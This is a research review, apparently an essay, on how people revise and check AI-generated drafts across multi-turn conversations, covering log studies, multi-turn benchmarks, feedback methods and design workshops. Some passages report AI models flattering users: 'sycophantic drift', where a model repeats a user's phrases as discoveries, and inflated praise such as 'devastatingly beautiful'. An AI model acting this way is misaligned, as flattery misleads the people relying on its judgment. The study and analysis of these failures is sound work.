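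### More direction and less questioning when Claude makes an artifact

Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, in 12.3% of the conversations Anthropic studied (1,209 of them). In these conversations, people were more likely than in the others to clarify the goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify the format (by 14.5 points). But they were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7) or question the reasoning (by 3.1).

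A drop of a few percentage points can be large relative to the starting rate. Fact-checking fell from 9.2% to 5.5% in conversations with artifacts, making it about 40% less common. Spotting missing context was about 25% less common, and questioning the reasoning about 20%. ThePrint, an Indian news site, mistook the 5.2-point drop in spotting missing context for a rate and reported that only 5.2% of users could do it in these cases. Users did so in 15.8% of artifact conversations.

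About 66 of the 1,209 artifact conversations included a fact check. At the rate for other conversations, about 111 would have. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The drop in how often users questioned the reasoning is less certain, with a margin of error that puts it between about 1 and 5 percentage points if each conversation is treated as independent.

Artifact conversations combined more iteration with less questioning. Based on Anthropic's rates for conversations with and without iteration, about 17% of artifact conversations should have included questioning (0.941 × 17.9% + 0.059 × 3.2%), but only 13% did. Iterating and questioning may go together across all conversations, but users who make artifacts often iterate without questioning, as the coordinator did when she asked for a warmer letter but didn't question the 40% figure.

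Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished. Artifacts may more often involve tasks where accuracy matters less than appearance or function, such as designing an interface. Or users may evaluate artifacts where Anthropic can't see, by running the code, trying the app or showing the draft to a colleague.

The last explanation could account for the whole drop even if people check artifacts just as often as other outputs. The rate in the log is the share of users who check facts multiplied by the share of those users who do it in the chat. Suppose 20% of users check facts whether or not the conversation includes an artifact. If 46% of them check in the chat when there is no artifact and only 27.5% do when there is one, the logged rate would fall from 9.2% to 5.5%.

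Anthropic gives only a total for documents, apps and code, though separate figures would help to choose among the explanations. A drop caused by testing outside the chat should be concentrated in code and apps, which people can run, while one caused by a finished look should also appear in reports and funding letters. Anthropic describes the relationships as correlational, but the technology news site The Decoder ran the story under the headline that polished AI output "makes users less likely to check for errors." The finding fits the theory that polish discourages scrutiny, but is only weak evidence for that theory while the other explanations remain open.

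### How people follow up when they are writing

Mysore and colleagues studied what writers ask for after the first draft in 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat. All the sessions were in English and had at least two user messages. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the follow-ups into types, such as restating the request, asking for more outputs, asking a question, changing the style and adding content. The common types each appeared in roughly 18–30% of sessions.

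The researchers then used principal component analysis, a statistical method which combines types of follow-up that tend to occur in the same sessions into a smaller number of patterns. Seven patterns captured 80–85% of the variation in both services. Most consisted mainly of one type of follow-up, which suggests that writers tend to steer a text in one way at a time. But the average session had only two follow-ups, which left little room for a mixture.

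The patterns varied with the kind of text. People who wanted something catchy, such as a product name or an email subject line, often asked for more options. People writing cover letters and other professional documents asked what such documents should contain. They also added facts that only they could know, such as their skills and past jobs, and people writing emails or speeches added personal stories. These messages would look the same whether the draft showed writers what was missing, as Schön's account of design would predict, or they knew from the start what they would need to add and left it for later.

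Users explicitly said they were pleased or displeased in only 1–5% of sessions, so a company that relied on such comments would learn nothing from most sessions. Users more often restate a request, which can suggest that something was wrong with the output, but they may also have changed their minds.

None of the follow-up types is about accuracy. If the coordinator had asked where the 40% came from, GPT-4o would probably have classified her message as a question about the output, the same category as a question about how long a cover letter should be. The study is therefore good evidence of how writers shape a text, but it doesn't measure how often they doubt its accuracy.

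### Corrections to agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task with tools, for example by editing files and running commands. Users often have to tell an agent that something has gone wrong. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaForge*, analyzed about 16,000 agent sessions, half from one company's internal assistant and the rest from two public datasets. About 76% of the sessions had more than one user message, and the median among these was ten. Users signaled an error in 38.7% of them.

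Lv and colleagues sorted the corrections by what users complained about:

| Type of correction | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent lost track of earlier information | about 7,000 |
| It took the wrong approach | about 2,100 |
| It used the wrong format | about 1,900 |
| It ignored an instruction | 714 |
| It made something up | 316 |

These figures are rough because the researchers found corrections by searching for words and phrases such as "wrong," "error," "fix" and "try again." A programmer who types "now fix the login page" may be giving the agent its next job, but the search counts the message as a correction. The researchers also used keywords to sort corrections by type. "Again" marks a message as a complaint about lost information, so every "try again" lands in the largest category, whatever the user was unhappy about. The count for invented material is small, but agents may invent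 things more often than it suggests, because a user has to notice the invention and describe it with one of the listed words.

Lv and colleagues also report corrections in 2.0% of single-message sessions and conclude that corrections are 19 times as common in longer ones. But only messages after the first can count as corrections under their rule, so the rate for single-message sessions should be zero, which makes the 19-fold ratio unreliable.

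In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method to study coding sessions. Their dataset, which supplied a quarter of the sessions that Lv and colleagues analyzed, had grown by September 2026 to almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user messages. They used a language model to classify whether each message, given the conversation before it, corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in about 46% of their messages, or 50% counting the times they interrupted the agent while it was working.

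The 46% is a share of messages, whereas the 38.7% is a share of sessions. If users pushed back in 46% of messages, nearly every ten-message session would contain some pushback. The two studies covered different kinds of work, but part of the gap must come from how they identified corrections. The classifier instructions in a third study, *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), show how much the definition matters. They count a question that doubts the agent's choice as a correction, but not a request for an explanation. Anthropic's index, by contrast, counts asking Claude to explain its rationale as questioning the reasoning.

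Sessions with frequent pushback can still succeed. A language model scored 87.5% of the sessions in SWE-chat at least 50 out of 100 for success, and its ratings were close to those that people gave a sample of 100 sessions. Developers seem to correct agents as a normal part of getting work done. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) reports that developers in 11,579 other coding sessions rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they went. They also left some of the checking to the agent, which can test code by running it.

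Unlike ordinary chat logs, SWE-chat also links each session to the code that the developer committed, or saved to the project. This let Baumann and colleagues measure acceptance directly. They found that 59% of the code that agents wrote was committed, and that users decided not to keep most of the rest. The committed share was 44% in an earlier, smaller release of about 6,000 sessions.

The researchers also used a program to scan the committed code for known types of security weakness, and compared sessions by how much of that code the agent had written. Commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.15 when the agent and the user both wrote some and 0.12 when the user wrote everything. Yet users pushed back at about the same rate in all three cases, and they kept a larger share of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything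 (65%) than when they shared the writing (56%).

A user can therefore correct an agent constantly and still accept its security flaws. The comparison doesn't prove that relying on the agent caused the flaws, since people may hand over different kinds of projects. Baumann and colleagues also warn that the higher share of code kept could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. The developers were early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and they may be either more careful or less careful than most.

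### What people type, and what they read, know or check elsewhere

Logs are good evidence of what people ask for. Across several services, people revise their requests, add details and change the style far more often than they visibly check a fact. Researchers can also use logs to study how these habits differ between kinds of work and whether they change as models improve. Anthropic plans to compare new users with experienced ones, which it could not do with one week of conversations.

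It is hard to tell from a log what a user noticed. In *Invisible Failures*, Potts and Sudhof tried to count the errors that users did not react to. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that 63% of their 100,000 WildChat conversations contained a failure, and that in 79% of those conversations the user gave no sign of a problem. When only conversations with more than one user message were counted, the 79% fell to 50%. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a user who sends only one message cannot object in a later one.

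The most common pattern was the "walkaway," in which the user stops typing before reaching the goal. The model has to infer this from silence, but users also stop when they have what they need, as the coordinator did when she was ready to finish her letter by hand. Potts and Sudhof also describe a "confidence trap," in which the user accepts a confident but wrong answer without challenging it. The log can show that the user didn't challenge the answer, but we can only guess whether they accepted it unless they later build on the error.

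Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The share of invisible failures is weak evidence about users, however, because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers.

People also type little of what they think. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu and colleagues found that users wrote an average of 150 words over seven messages, or about 21 words a message, in 1,000 conversations about a single task. A user who checks a claim against her own knowledge and finds it correct has no reason to say so. Mysore and colleagues had to infer users' goals from the messages in their logs because they could not ask the users.

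If Anthropic's classifier is accurate, its 8.7% figure is a minimum for the share of conversations in which users checked a fact, because the logs don't show checking done elsewhere. The true share could be much higher. Researchers can survey people about the checking they do elsewhere, and run experiments with planted errors to measure directly which mistakes users accept.

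## Scripted conversations: whether another turn improves the output

Users' conversations differ, so it is hard to tell from a log whether a follow-up helped. Researchers therefore script the user's messages in advance, or have a second language model simulate the user, and score the output after each turn. They can then run the same conversation many times, changing only the wording of a follow-up or the order in which the user gives facts, to study the model's behavior separately from the user's.

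A scripted user doesn't get tired, changes its goal only when scripted to, and never accepts a draft because it reads well, as the food bank's coordinator did. Scripted conversations can therefore test whether "make it warmer" produces a warmer letter, but not whether she will notice the false 40% figure in it.

### Twelve rounds of "improve it"

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran 12-turn conversations with four models on 50 tasks in each of three areas. For each task, the model had to propose a scientific idea from a keyword, solve a data-analysis problem in Python, or solve a very hard competition math problem. The first message set the task. In each of the next 11 turns, the model received its previous output and one instruction.

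Some instructions were vague, such as "This code is good, improve it," "make it better" or "refine it." Others were specific and asked for a more novel or more practical idea, faster or more readable code, or a math solution with more detail or a different method. The researchers ran the code against tests. They used Google's Gemini models to compare the math answers with the correct ones and to rate the ideas for originality, feasibility and clarity.

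Ideas changed most in the first few turns and had settled by about the fifth. Requests for novelty made them more original early on but less feasible later. Requests for practicality brought Claude Sonnet 4's ideas close to the top ratings for feasibility and clarity by turn 8. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly repeated itself. At turn 12, fewer than 9% of its short phrases were new, although under the novelty prompt its text had grown to 16 times its original length.

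Javaji and colleagues say the gains in code come early, but the stronger models did best on turn 1, before any feedback. Claude passed the tests on up to 90% of problems then, and pass rates often fell to nearly zero by turn 4. Under vague prompts, its programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. The experiment's design probably explains part of the fall in pass rates. From turn 2 on, the model no longer saw the problem, so it could easily drop a requirement that the tests still checked. Chatbots normally keep the earlier messages, so the experiment is closer to pasting code into a new chat and asking for an improvement.

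Specific instructions gave more control, but sometimes made another quality of the output worse. Asking for readable code raised the readability of one model's programs from 8.6 to 9.1 out of 10. When the researchers asked Claude for speed, its rating for keeping the code in proportion to the problem fell from 9.3 to 2.4.

In math, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the twelve turns and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%, with most new correct answers appearing in turns 8 to 12. Asking the models to elaborate on each step worked far better than the other requests, with accuracy reaching 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama at the last turn. Accuracy often stayed below 20% with requests for a different method.

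The 82% is hard to believe. It would put a small model ahead of Claude on olympiad-level problems, and only about 1% of the small model's phrases were new by turn 12, which leaves little room for new reasoning. The grader was a language model that was given all twelve versions and the correct answer, so it may have scored long explanations too highly. Writing out the steps may well help a model find a mistake, but a program should check the final answers before anyone relies on the size of this gain.

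A vague request leaves the model to work out what is wrong. *RefineBench* (2025) found that when models had to find their own faults, their answers got worse with each of five turns. When the feedback identified the faulty parts, the larger models corrected their answers almost perfectly within five turns, but a user can only give such feedback if they know what is wrong. "Improve it" would have given the model no particular reason to check the 40%, and even a direct challenge can lead a model to defend a wrong answer or abandon a correct one.

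### When the instructions arrive in pieces

People also use later turns to supply what they left out of the first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this worsens models' output. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into small pieces, or "shards". A model playing the user then revealed at most one shard per turn.

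One of the problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the last message mentions the melting. Once the rate and the target have been given, a model can already answer "three hours." But 8 snowballs melt every hour, leaving a net gain of 12, so the model has to discard that answer after the last message and divide 60 by 12, which gives five hours.

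The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries, math and summaries, and ran every conversation ten times. Splitting the instructions across several turns lowered scores by an average of 39% compared with giving them all at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 out of 100 on code and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The wording of the pieces explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message kept 95% of their original performance.

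An average score doesn't show whether a model is unable to do a task or does it inconsistently. A model that scores 60 every time has the same average as one that scores 100 in six runs out of ten and 0 in the other four, but only the second can do the task. Laban and colleagues therefore measured *aptitude*, a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), and *unreliability*, the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th percentile minus the 10th). Spreading out the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and more than doubled unreliability. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended heavily on how the conversation went.

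The researchers identified four causes. Models attempted a full answer too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then built on these attempts, even wrong ones, and their answers became bloated. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in the middle. They also wrote long replies, which introduced more assumptions that they could later mistake for the user's requirements. The two models that reasoned at length before answering did no better, and their replies were about a third longer. Even splitting an instruction into two messages made results less reliable.

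Repeating the requirements helped, as these scores for four of the tasks show:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with a full recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

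The most useful comparison for someone who is drafting is between the second and last rows. In both, the user's final message contains every requirement, but GPT-4o scores 14 points lower when that message comes at the end of a long conversation, so the earlier exchange itself lowers the score. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the researchers recommend that users whose conversation has gone wrong ask the model to summarize all their requests, then start a new chat with the summary.

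This advice is compatible with Schön's view that people discover what they want by making things. The coordinator could use several drafts to find out that she wants a warm tone and the villages mentioned first, then open a new chat with those requirements and her original notes, leaving out the old drafts and the 40% figure in them.

The 39% may be too high or too low for real conversations. Few people reveal exactly one fact at a time, and a person who saw "three hours" might object at once that the model had forgotten the melting. On the other hand, the simulated user always supplied everything the task required. In the conference version, Laban and colleagues (2026) explain that they also credited each model with its best answer from any turn, a benefit users don't get when they cannot tell which answer is right.

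### Conversations in which nothing is missing

In Laban and colleagues' test, the model lacks information until the last turn. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by ending each conversation with a request that makes sense by itself, after up to seven earlier requests on related topics. GPT-4.1 judged each model's reply at the end of the conversation against the same model's reply to the final request alone. A win rate of 50% means the conversation made no difference.

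GPT-5 Chat won 40.2% of these comparisons. The newer GPT-5.2 was at only a slight disadvantage, winning 47.6%, and Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, won 53.2%. An older version of GPT-4 generated the earlier replies in the conversations, so every model was tested on the same text, but stronger models may have done worse if they imitated those replies.

Graf and colleagues think training data is one cause, because openly published training recipes rely mainly on single exchanges. When they added 10,000 artificial multi-turn conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, its win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. This method, which trains the model to reproduce example replies, also lowered its scores on tests of knowledge and following instructions. A second method, which trains the model to prefer the better of two replies, mostly avoided lowering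 those scores and raised the win rate from 35.0% to 44.2% with 20,000 conversations.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

Newer models lose less performance, but most still lose a lot. The Decoder reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Losses shrank most on Python coding, where some models lost only 10–20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kinds of task on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Luna's loss was therefore about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. This comparison within the study matters more than the absolute figures, because GPT-4o lost about 28 points on average in the original experiment. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model's score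 on ordinary tests is a poor guide to how much its score will drop in a conversation.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a larger average loss, 36.3 percentage points, across eight models. In code, however, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition, perhaps because developers have worked hard on coding agents. For factual questions, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a relative drop of 17% across ten models, and letting the models look up documents did not eliminate it. All these tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra.

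In some of the newer scripts, users change their minds. In *You Changed Your Mind*, the models' scores fell another 5.6 points when the user proposed a change and went through with it, and 8.1 points when the user proposed a change and then decided against it, although this left the task the same as before. Much of this confusion remained when the whole history appeared in a single message, so the models had trouble working out which version of the request still applied. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) likewise found relative drops of up to about 30% when goals developed during the conversation.

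On MultiChallenge, Scale Labs' test of realistic multi-turn conversations, models did worse at editing earlier versions of their own replies than at following instructions or recalling information. A user who writes "go back to the second version, but keep the new ending" is asking for this kind of edit. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.67 on the test, nearly double the score of the earliest Gemini model tested.

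### Editing the draft instead of describing the change

If a model's old mistakes mislead it, removing them should help. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting the model's earlier replies partly restored its performance on split-up math problems. Li and colleagues replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks scored simply as right or wrong, this corrected 51% of the wrong answers but made 15% of the right ones wrong. It helped most when the model had to issue commands to other software, and it hurt on coding tasks, where the model can often build on an earlier version.

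*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the user corrects the faulty words directly in the model's draft and deletes the later text that depends on them. The model then continues from the corrected point as though it had written the correction itself. With ordinary feedback, the user describes the error in a message, and the model rewrites the whole text with the faulty version still in its context.

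The coordinator would change "40%" to "25%," cut any argument built on the wrong figure, and let the model write the rest of the letter again. The sentences before the edit would not change.

The researchers compared the methods on five sets of problems in math, science, coding and logic, using five fairly small models. GPT-5-mini played the expert. It could see the correct answers for most of the problems, and it pointed out the earliest serious error without giving away the solution. This table gives the share of problems two of the models had solved before any feedback and after nine rounds of it:

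| Problems | Model | Before feedback | Ordinary feedback | Edited draft sent as a new message | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard math | Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Hard math | Gemma 3 4B | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Graduate-level science | Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Graduate-level science | Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

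In the fifth column, the model received the edited draft as a new message with the old conversation still in place. This separates the effect of the edit from the effect of continuing directly from the corrected text. On the science problems, most of the benefit came from the edit. On the math problems, the edit helped Qwen only when it could also continue directly from the corrected text.

In-place feedback also saves computation. Suppose a draft is 600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) long and the mistake comes after the first 400. With in-place feedback, the model writes about 200 new tokens instead of 600. After nine rounds of ordinary feedback, the model would also have to read nine old drafts, or 5,400 tokens, while in-place feedback keeps only the current draft.

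Choi and colleagues also tried the method with 15 people who had each written at least one paper in English. The participants revised machine-written summaries of papers they knew, by sending messages, editing in place, or mixing the two. On 10-point scales, they rated in-place editing above messages on all five questions, including satisfaction with the result. The largest difference was in fatigue. The model rewrote the whole summary after each message, so participants had to reread all of it. Some found that the model had undone changes they had already accepted.

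Participants gave the highest ratings to combining messages with direct edits. They typically used messages to reorganize a summary and then fixed details by hand. Messages worked better when participants knew the direction they wanted but not the words. The ratings came from a small group and don't show that the final summaries contained fewer errors. Most commercial providers don't offer a way for a model to continue from edited text. In-place feedback can also only pass on a correction the user already has. The simulated expert always had one, but the coordinator did not.

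### Training a model to ask first

A model could also avoid early mistakes by asking for missing information before it writes. Standard training discourages this, since it mostly rewards a model for how good its next reply looks, and a complete draft usually looks more helpful than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, changed the reward. For each possible reply, they simulated several ways in which the conversation might continue and scored where it ended up:

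reward = average over simulated continuations of (task success + interactivity − length penalty).

The length penalty grows with the number of tokens the user reads and writes, up to a maximum of 1. A question therefore gets a high reward if the answer leads to a better document and a low reward if it only lengthens the conversation.

Wu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared them with the original model, both with and without an instruction to ask questions. They report that training improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the better of these two baselines. The gains were modest in absolute terms. With the training method behind that average, accuracy on math rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, the pass rate for code from 11.0% to 13.0%, and a score for how closely a document matched its target from 35.0 to 36.8. Another training method did somewhat better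 on code (14.0%) and documents (38.5) but worse on math (13.0%). The instruction alone gave smaller gains and sometimes made the model ask unnecessary questions.

The trial with people is more relevant to drafting. Wu and colleagues asked 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to write documents with an assistant, without telling them which kind of model they were using. With the trained model, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time. The extra questions did not slow people down overall, presumably because they had less to repair later. Neither figure measures accuracy. A question about tone would have spared the coordinator her stiff first draft, but she had already given the model the two numbers it needed to calculate the percentage.

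### When a revision changes what the text says

So far, a revision has counted as successful if it met the request, but it can do that and still alter something the user wanted to keep. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested this on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They asked for five kinds of revision, including a general improvement, minimal edits and grammar corrections only.

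To compare the revisions, the researchers converted each essay into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays much further and in much the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits, and left them in a region where no student's essay had been.

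In one example, a student wrote that the transition to self-driving cars would cause "lingering tension" and that "perhaps" America was not ready. When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and wrote that the tension would "last until production costs are reduced," a claim the student had not made in that passage. A writer who has checked the facts in one version therefore has to check them again after a revision, or compare the two versions line by line.

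The distances overstate the problem somewhat. They reflect changes in wording as well as meaning, and some of the rewriting may have been a response to the expert's comments on content, which the models received along with the instruction to correct only the grammar. All 86 essays were also about the same subject.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment with real users. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of these 55, 28 had the model write little or none of their text, including 12 who refused to have it write any. The other 27 used it extensively. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side.

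The 70% rise is relative, so if 30% of essays would otherwise have been neutral, it would bring the share to 51%. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them, and would have produced more neutral essays anyway. With only 27 heavy users, each essay also shifts their percentage by almost four points. The heavy users reported significantly more often that the essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

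## How designers and writers use the exchange to think

Researchers study how people's aims change as drafts appear by watching them work, asking them to think aloud, or interviewing them afterward. These studies are small and many have no comparison group, but they record people's reasons, which are mostly missing from conversation logs.

### A songwriter and three long conversations

The most detailed record comes from *Musical Mirrors* (Xiao, 2026), which analyzes Xiao's own conversations with ChatGPT about 16 pieces (songs in several languages and three piano solos) that Xiao wrote between July 2025 and March 2026. The three threads contain 2,978 messages from Xiao, about ten a day, and slightly more replies from ChatGPT. Xiao wrote all the words and music and used the model only to discuss them. Xiao then used language models to help find recurring patterns and possible examples in the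 threads, and checked the results by hand.

The clearest example is the song "Gaze." On October 25, 2025, Xiao sent ChatGPT a first draft of six short lines about longing to hold someone's gaze. Over the next four hours, Xiao sent more than thirty revisions, each changing a word or structural detail. In one, Xiao changed "an endless maze" to "your endless maze." GPT-5 replied that the song was no longer an abstract meditation, because the maze now belonged to the person being addressed. Xiao could then decide whether that was the intended effect, and kept "your."

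Xiao had already given the song its new direction when the model replied with an interpretation of what the new word did. In Schön's account of reflection-in-action, designers have to see for themselves what a move has done to the work. Here the model described the effect, and Xiao judged whether the description was right and whether the effect was welcome.

Keeping the model in this role took effort. On the fourth day, Xiao told it to be "a mirror and a sounding board," and had to repeat the instruction often because it kept offering lyrics of its own. Xiao also challenged the model's praise by asking for its basis. Early on, GPT-4o called a song cycle "devastatingly beautiful." Months later, GPT-5.2 compared the use of the Latin text in a requiem from the same period with settings by Fauré, Britten and Pärt. Xiao can't tell how much of this improvement came from newer models and how much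 from better instructions.

Xiao describes two ways such conversations go wrong. In *sycophantic drift*, the model repeats the user's own words as though they were a discovery. When Xiao mentioned the "prismatic quality" of Xiao's voice, Claude quickly adopted the phrase. In *magical overinterpretation*, the model turns an ambiguous text into a grand story. Given some French songs with little explanation, Gemini suggested that the singer felt responsible for a betrayal in a past life.

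Someone studying their own work knows what each change was for, which a log may not show. Xiao's study can show that a person can work this way for months, and it describes what that required. It can't show how often the method would help other people, or whether the songs are better than they would have been with a notebook or a patient friend. Xiao also chose the examples after seeing how the songs turned out. When Xiao asked GPT-5 to compare the versions of "Gaze," it replied that the first draft had already contained "the entire seed" of the song. Xiao accepts this reading, but it would apply to almost any first draft that someone later finished.

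### How prompts change from round to round

Unlike Xiao, who began with finished lines, designers using an image or interface generator often begin with a description. In *Vibe to Code*, Sato (2026) observed five Japanese interface designers with 11 to 20 years of experience. Each had 30 minutes to design the top section of a web page for a fictional business software service. They used Figma Make, which generates interfaces from text, and thought aloud as they worked. Sato analyzed 34 steps, each consisting of a prompt, its result and the designer's reaction. A second researcher coded the same steps independently.

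Sato sorted the wording of designers' prompts into three levels: impressions ("modern feel"), design terms ("grid layout") and exact values (a color code or a font size). Four of the designers reached exact values and then deliberately returned to vaguer language, nine times in all. One had specified a color, a font size and the line spacing, then asked for "something with more startup energy," explaining that there had been too many numbers. At some point, these four also stopped giving instructions and asked the tool for several options to choose from.

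Designers questioned their own wording or assumptions in 7 of 10 steps where only the tone or atmosphere was wrong, but in 1 of 6 where only the layout or a technical detail was wrong. One designer who had asked for a "modern" site got something that looked like an official bank page, and began to wonder what "modern" had meant. The likely reason is that designers have to work out what the right mood would be before they can correct it, whereas a misplaced button has an obvious fix.

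The fifth designer kept adding detail. The tool mostly produced the values requested, but the designer felt that something was off, couldn't explain it, and wanted to give up. Sato suggests that the designer and the tool "disagreed" about what a landing page is, since the designer expected one full of content and the tool produced a sparse one. This designer also had the least experience with AI tools, so inexperience could explain the failure just as well.

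The study is weaker than its neat categories suggest. Sato counts a return to vague language as strategic only if the designer gives a deliberate reason for it. The fifth designer also returned to vague language, asking for "something just... better," but Sato did not count this because the designer was confused. Sato's definition therefore partly creates the link between strategic returns and success. In several places, the paper quotes different prompts for the same step of a session, which makes its detailed counts hard to trust. The study is better evidence that experienced designers sometimes become vaguer on purpose than of how often they do it.

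Prompts develop differently when the system asks the questions. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a tool that offers users visual choices between rounds and adds their answers to the prompt. In one interior design session, the prompt grew eightfold over six rounds, to 160 words. The early rounds settled the general look and composition, and later ones dealt with the window treatments, the ceiling and the material of a side table. This narrowing reflects the tool's questions as much as the person's thinking.

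Designers can write a longer prompt without changing their aim. *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025) describes two requests that designers made to ChatGPT. The first was to refine the combination of fabric and Lego in a children's seat, which kept the concept and improved a detail. The second was for an alternative design of a baby rocking chair with modular components, which changed the kind of chair they were making.

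Starting again can also be a sign of frustration. In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) studied 24 people using Marble, a commercial tool that turns a text description into a 3D scene. They could easily describe a theme or an atmosphere but struggled to specify layout and scale. After each revision, they had to wait for the new scene and then explore it again. Some rewrote their prompts from scratch when refinements failed. A researcher who saw only the new prompt might mistake it for a new idea, even if the user still wanted the same cabin with the fireplace moved.

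### When a picture changes the question

The clearest cases of people changing the problem itself come from members of the public rather than professional designers. In *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*, Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026) studied 31 visitors to a science museum in Japan, from schoolchildren to people over 60. In eight groups, the visitors spent about half an hour imagining a future city with digital signs. A facilitator summarized each group's discussion in a prompt, showed the group the resulting image, and repeated this for two to four rounds. The researchers analyzed audio recordings, worksheets, prompts and images.

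One group proposed displays on bridges, road surfaces and guardrails, but disliked the city they had designed when they saw these ideas together in one picture. One participant said that everything felt "too artificial," and another thought it looked like a place with a lot of crime. The group moved from asking where to put signs to asking whether a city should have them. A third participant, whose thinking had changed during the discussion, suggested that physical signs might disappear altogether and each person might see only the information they wanted.

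A group of children responded differently to their picture, asking for wider sidewalks and smaller vehicles. These were sensible improvements, but they did not question what the street was for. Age and the facilitators' approaches may each explain some of the difference. The children's facilitator had asked them to critique the image, while the other group's facilitator followed up objections by asking what kind of city its members would prefer.

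An image can also supply an idea by accident. Another group's picture showed partly transparent signs, although nobody had asked for them. This led one participant to suggest that transparent signs could provide information without spoiling the view.

But the pictures also made it easy to lose ideas. In one group, several people wanted signs to help in disasters, for example by giving information about missing people and relief supplies. The facilitator put these ideas in the prompt, but they were barely visible in the picture, which showed mainly roads. The group went on to discuss lanes and traffic, though it never decided that disasters were unimportant. One participant asked, "Is the park somewhere else?" and made no further recorded contribution.

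Kubota and colleagues found a similar drift in other groups. People developed the appearance and position of the signs in detail, but gave less attention to their purpose, the information they would provide and how they would get power. The researchers had no groups working without images, so they can't say how much of this would have happened anyway in a half-hour discussion. The lead researcher had also formed the impression during the workshops that images drew attention to what could be seen. To avoid finding only what they expected, the researchers looked for concerns that groups had kept. For example, the group that stopped discussing disasters still wanted signs that responded to changing conditions, and proposed real-time traffic guidance.

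### Design fixation

Pictures may also encourage *design fixation*, or attachment to a first solution, which Subramonyam and colleagues warn about. The workshop group that rejected its own city avoided this fixation.

In a 2024 experiment by Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and other researchers, people using AI-generated images showed more fixation and produced fewer original ideas, according to Kubota and colleagues. The proposed cause is that users get a detailed, finished-looking picture before they have had much time to explore. Image generators have changed a great deal since then, but this still happens.

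In a follow-up study, *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) tried making the process slower and the pictures rougher. In each of three 20-minute tasks, nine design students designed a mascot for an app, using AI images for inspiration and drawing their own ideas on paper. They prompted the image generator with text in one task, a sketch in another, and a sketch with a few descriptive tags in the third. Two experts who did not know which method a student had used grouped and rated the 177 drawings.

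They measured originality by how few other students had a similar idea:

originality = 1 − (other students with an idea in the same group ÷ all other students).

If two of the other eight students had drawn a similar mascot, for example, the score would be 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

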